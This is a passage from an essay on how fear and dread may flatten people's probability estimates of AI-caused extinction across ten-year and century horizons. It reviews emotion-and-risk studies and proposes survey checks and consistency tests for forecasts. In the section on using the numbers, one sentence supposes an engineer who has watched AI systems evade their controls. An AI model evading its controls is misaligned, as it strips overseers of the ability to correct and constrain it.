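If feeling flattens answers, worried people's answers should be closer together than other people's, not just higher. Most research on fear has looked only at how high estimates are. *The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 results from 68 samples with 9,544 participants. Fear was associated with more cautious choices and higher estimates of risk, with an average correlation of 0.22. For estimates of likelihood alone, the average was 0.17, so fear accounted for about 3% of the variation. Results also differed widely between studies, and Wake and colleagues could not identify why.

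The replication of Lerner and Keltner's research has the same limitation. Lu, Efendic and Feldman (2025), in *Associations of Fear, Anger, Happiness, and Hope With Risk Judgments*, surveyed 780 Americans online. Participants answered questions about how fearful, angry, happy and hopeful they generally were, then rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, such as developing cancer or receiving a good job offer, compared with other people of their age and sex.

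More fearful people were less optimistic overall, as Lerner and Keltner had found in *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), and this was also true of the bad events considered separately. Lerner and Keltner had also found that angry people made optimistic estimates, but this did not replicate for bad events, about which angrier people were more pessimistic. The link between fear and pessimism has therefore held up, but the replication could not show that fear causes pessimism, because Lu and colleagues only measured emotions and left out the original experiment that changed them. Their rating scale would also be useless for extinction, since nobody can have a higher than average chance of dying in an event that kills everyone.

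A survey about AI should ask about feelings towards the disaster itself, for example, "When you pictured the event in this question, how much dread did you feel?", because general mood is a poor substitute. Mandel and Vartanian (2010), in *Bush v. Bin Laden*, showed 120 students in Toronto a frightening film clip, an infuriating one or a film of abstract shapes. The students then rated how much of a threat either George W. Bush or Osama bin Laden posed. Fear averaged 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8 after the frightening clip, compared with 0.8 after the shapes, but the threat ratings did not differ significantly between the three groups. Students in a worse mood did see more threat, but their feelings about the man they rated accounted for the connection.

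Even a well-worded question can't show whether worry causes flat answers. A person who thinks superintelligence will arrive in 2029 and may kill everyone has a reason to feel dread and a separate reason to give flat answers. For example, 60% of people who expect superintelligence soon might give flat answers, compared with 20% of people who expect it later, whether or not they are worried. If 70% of worried people and 30% of unworried people expect it soon, then 48% of worried people and 32% of unworried people will give flat answers, even though worry had no effect on anyone's answers. Researchers should therefore compare worried and unworried people who hold similar views about timing. They should also ask how much dread the dull hazard arouses, to confirm that it is dull.

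### Changing how people feel

An experiment can settle the direction of cause by changing people's feelings at random. The November 2001 survey was also such an experiment. Before estimating any risks, each person was randomly assigned to write about what made them most afraid, most angry or most sad about the attacks. They then saw a picture and heard a recording chosen to strengthen that emotion. Lerner and her colleagues report in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* that fear raised people's estimates and anger lowered them.

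This is good evidence that emotion can change the probabilities people state, which most of the experiments on feeling described earlier did not measure. But there was no neutral group, so the difference between fear and anger could come mostly from one emotion. The recording for the fear group also warned of anthrax and bioterrorism, which may have given people new reasons to expect an attack. Every event also had the same 12-month deadline. If the researchers had asked a random half of each group about ten years instead, they could have seen whether fear flattened the answers as well as raising them.

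Researchers can frighten people without giving them new information about a risk by using something unrelated to it, as Mandel and Vartanian did, but unrelated feelings may work differently from feelings about the risk. Ferrer and Ellis (2021), in *Preliminary evidence for differential effects of integral and incidental emotions*, combined eight experiments with 5,336 participants. Anger about something else lowered people's perception of a risk, while anger about the risk itself raised it. Even when both kinds of emotion worked in the same direction, emotion about the risk had the larger effect. *Do Emotional Carryover Effects Carry Over* (2025), an experiment on how fear affects the value people put on lotteries, also casts doubt on some of the claimed effects of unrelated emotions. A horror film would therefore frighten people without telling them anything about AI, but that fear may not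 affect their risk estimates the way fear of AI would. A documentary about AI could make them afraid of AI, but its arguments could also change their estimates.

Using both vivid and dry descriptions of the same outcome is a reasonable compromise. Sunstein and Zeckhauser asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read only that the risk was of cancer, and others that the cancer was "very gruesome and intensely painful". The risk was either 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000,000.

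| | Average payment for 1 in 1,000,000 | Average payment for 1 in 100,000 | Larger risk divided by smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry description | $59 | $241 | 4.1 |
| Vivid description | $211 | $250 | 1.2 |

The vivid description hardly changed what students would pay to remove the larger risk, but it more than tripled what they would pay to remove the smaller one, as the argument about dread predicts. The evidence is weak because some groups had as few as 13 students, and an earlier version at the University of Chicago was also too small for firm conclusions. The students picked from seven amounts, the highest being "$800 or more", so many could not have offered ten times as much for the larger risk.

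An AI version would ask for probabilities instead of payments. Everyone would get the same definition of extinction, and a random half would also read a paragraph about what the last survivors see and feel. The paragraph should contain nothing about how AI caused the disaster, since a plausible method would be a reason to raise the estimate. Within each half, some people would answer for ten years and others for a century. The results could look like any of these:

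| | Ten years | A century | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry description | 5% | 20% | 15 points | 4 |
| Vivid description multiplies both answers | 10% | 40% | 30 points | 4 |
| Vivid description adds the same amount to both | 15% | 30% | 15 points | 2 |
| Vivid description pulls both towards 30% | 25% | 28% | 3 points | 1.1 |

In the third row, the ratio halves even though the vivid paragraph shifted both answers by the same amount. A researcher who looked only at ratios would call this flattening, but one who looked only at differences would not. Both measures fall only in the last row, so researchers should require that result before attributing flatter answers to feeling.

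The experiment needs many people because it compares one difference with another. With the standard deviation of 23 points used earlier, detecting a 5-point change in the gap requires about 660 people in each of the four groups, or 2,650 in all. If everyone answers for both periods, about 260 people could be enough, but the experiment would then have the usual drawbacks of a within-subject test.

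### Mistakes in both directions

Calm people can also give flat answers. Some expect the danger soon, and others have barely thought about AI and give the same polite guess each time. Under the first set of assumptions above, an observer who treats every flat answer as worry will label 490 people as worried, 280 of whom are not answering from feeling.

The opposite mistake, assuming that people whose answers differ are not answering from feeling, gets less attention. Fear can raise two answers and still leave them a sensible distance apart, as in the earlier example of 10% and 40%. In the table of 1,000 people, 90 of the 300 who answer from feeling do not give flat answers on AI, so comparing their two answers will never identify them. The vivid description might, because it would raise both numbers.

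Low flat answers are the easiest to misread. A person who says 0.1% for both periods may be calm, but may also be dismissing the subject or hoping that things will turn out well. Anger could also lower the answer. It lowered estimates of terrorism in the 2001 experiment, so someone irritated by talk of AI doom might give a lower number. The evidence about hope is weaker. Lu and colleagues found that more hopeful people were more optimistic about good events, but hope had no clear relationship with estimates of bad events once they accounted for the other three emotions. Happier people, however, were more optimistic about bad events.

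Asking about a dull hazard also helps here. If someone answers 0.1% to both AI questions but 2% and 15% to the same questions about the obsolete cables, something about AI in particular is keeping their answers the same. To find out what, the survey should ask about amusement, irritation and hope as well as dread.

### What to do with the number

A flat answer may still be close to the truth. How a person arrived at a number doesn't change how dangerous AI is, and someone who picks 10% out of dread may happen to be right. Dread can also reflect real evidence, as when an engineer who has watched several AI systems evade their controls feels uneasy before being able to explain why. If two flat answers conflict with the person's other beliefs, at least one of those answers or beliefs is wrong, but the rest may be correct.

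Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 20% chance within ten years and 20% within a century. She also says that if humanity survives the first ten years, the risk over the following ninety is 10%. Her three numbers can't all be right. If the ten-year answer is right, the century answer should be 28% (20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%). If the century answer is right, the ten-year answer should be about 11%. Someone who has to use her estimates and can't ask her more questions can widen them to 11–20% for ten years and 20–28% for a century.

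If she adds that she has thought for years about the risk over a century and just repeated the number for the decade, the user can keep the 20% for the century and discount only the ten-year figure, replacing it with 11%. Discounting part of an estimate can also raise the risk. In the earlier example, a person gives 20% to both catastrophe and extinction but thinks only 40 in 100 catastrophes would kill everyone. If the extinction figure is the one they had considered, their probability of catastrophe would have to rise to 50%.

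If a forecaster may be answering from feeling, their estimate deserves less weight beside other evidence, which might point higher or lower, but it should not be scaled down by that probability. For example, if an observer concludes there is a 68% chance that feeling produced a forecaster's 20%, it doesn't follow that the real risk is 32% of 20%.

### A sequence for one forecaster

1. Check that the forecaster has given a definite outcome and deadline. If not, and you can't ask, stop there. Hinton's 10–20% without a period can't be flat or steep.

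2. Ask for the probability of a second event that is nested with the first, preferably on another day and without repeating the first number.

3. If the two answers are close, ask for the belief that would justify this: the risk in the later years, or the share of disasters that would kill everyone. If the reply fits the numbers, treat them as a forecast and argue about the belief.

4. If the reply doesn't fit, explain the conflict and ask which number the forecaster would change. Use the revised numbers, or a range if they can't decide. Most users can stop here, since they now have the best estimate that the forecaster can offer, whatever produced the first one.

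5. If the cause matters, for example because you are choosing whom to consult again, ask about three dull hazards over the same periods. If the answers are flat on those too, the forecaster probably has trouble with long-range questions in general, and all of their long-range estimates need wider ranges.

6. If only the AI answers are flat, ask where the number came from and what the forecaster feels when picturing the event. A remembered headline points to deference. Strong feeling with no other explanation makes it reasonable to say that feeling *probably* influenced the number, but not to say by how much.

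### A sequence for a survey

A survey can go further because it can assign people to groups at random. The researcher should set the limit for calling answers flat before collecting data, then read down the table and stop at the first result in the middle column.

| Check | Result that makes feeling unnecessary as an explanation | Result that justifies going on |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the answers that different groups gave to their first question | The answers are about as far apart as people's beliefs imply | The answers are clearly closer together than that |
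| Set aside people who misremember the question or whose beliefs explain their numbers | The remaining answers are well separated | The remaining answers are still flat |
| Compare AI with several dull hazards | The answers are equally flat on both | The answers are flatter on AI |
| Compare people with more and less dread who hold similar views about timing | Both groups are equally flat, and the survey is large enough to rule out a difference that matters | People with more dread are flatter |
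| Compare vivid and dry descriptions | The difference and the ratio between the two periods stay the same | Both shrink with the vivid description |

If the data are too sparse to choose between the columns, the researcher needs more respondents before going on. The fourth check is the least reliable reason to stop, because people may not report their feelings accurately. A researcher who has the resources for the experiment in the last row should therefore run it anyway.

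Survey results that fall in the right-hand column of the last row show that feeling can flatten answers in this group. They can also give a minimum for how often this happens. If 40% of people who read the dry description give flat answers, compared with 50% of those who read the vivid one, the added vividness flattened the answers of at least one person in ten. The experiment can't identify those people or show how many of the 40% were answering from dread even without the vivid description.
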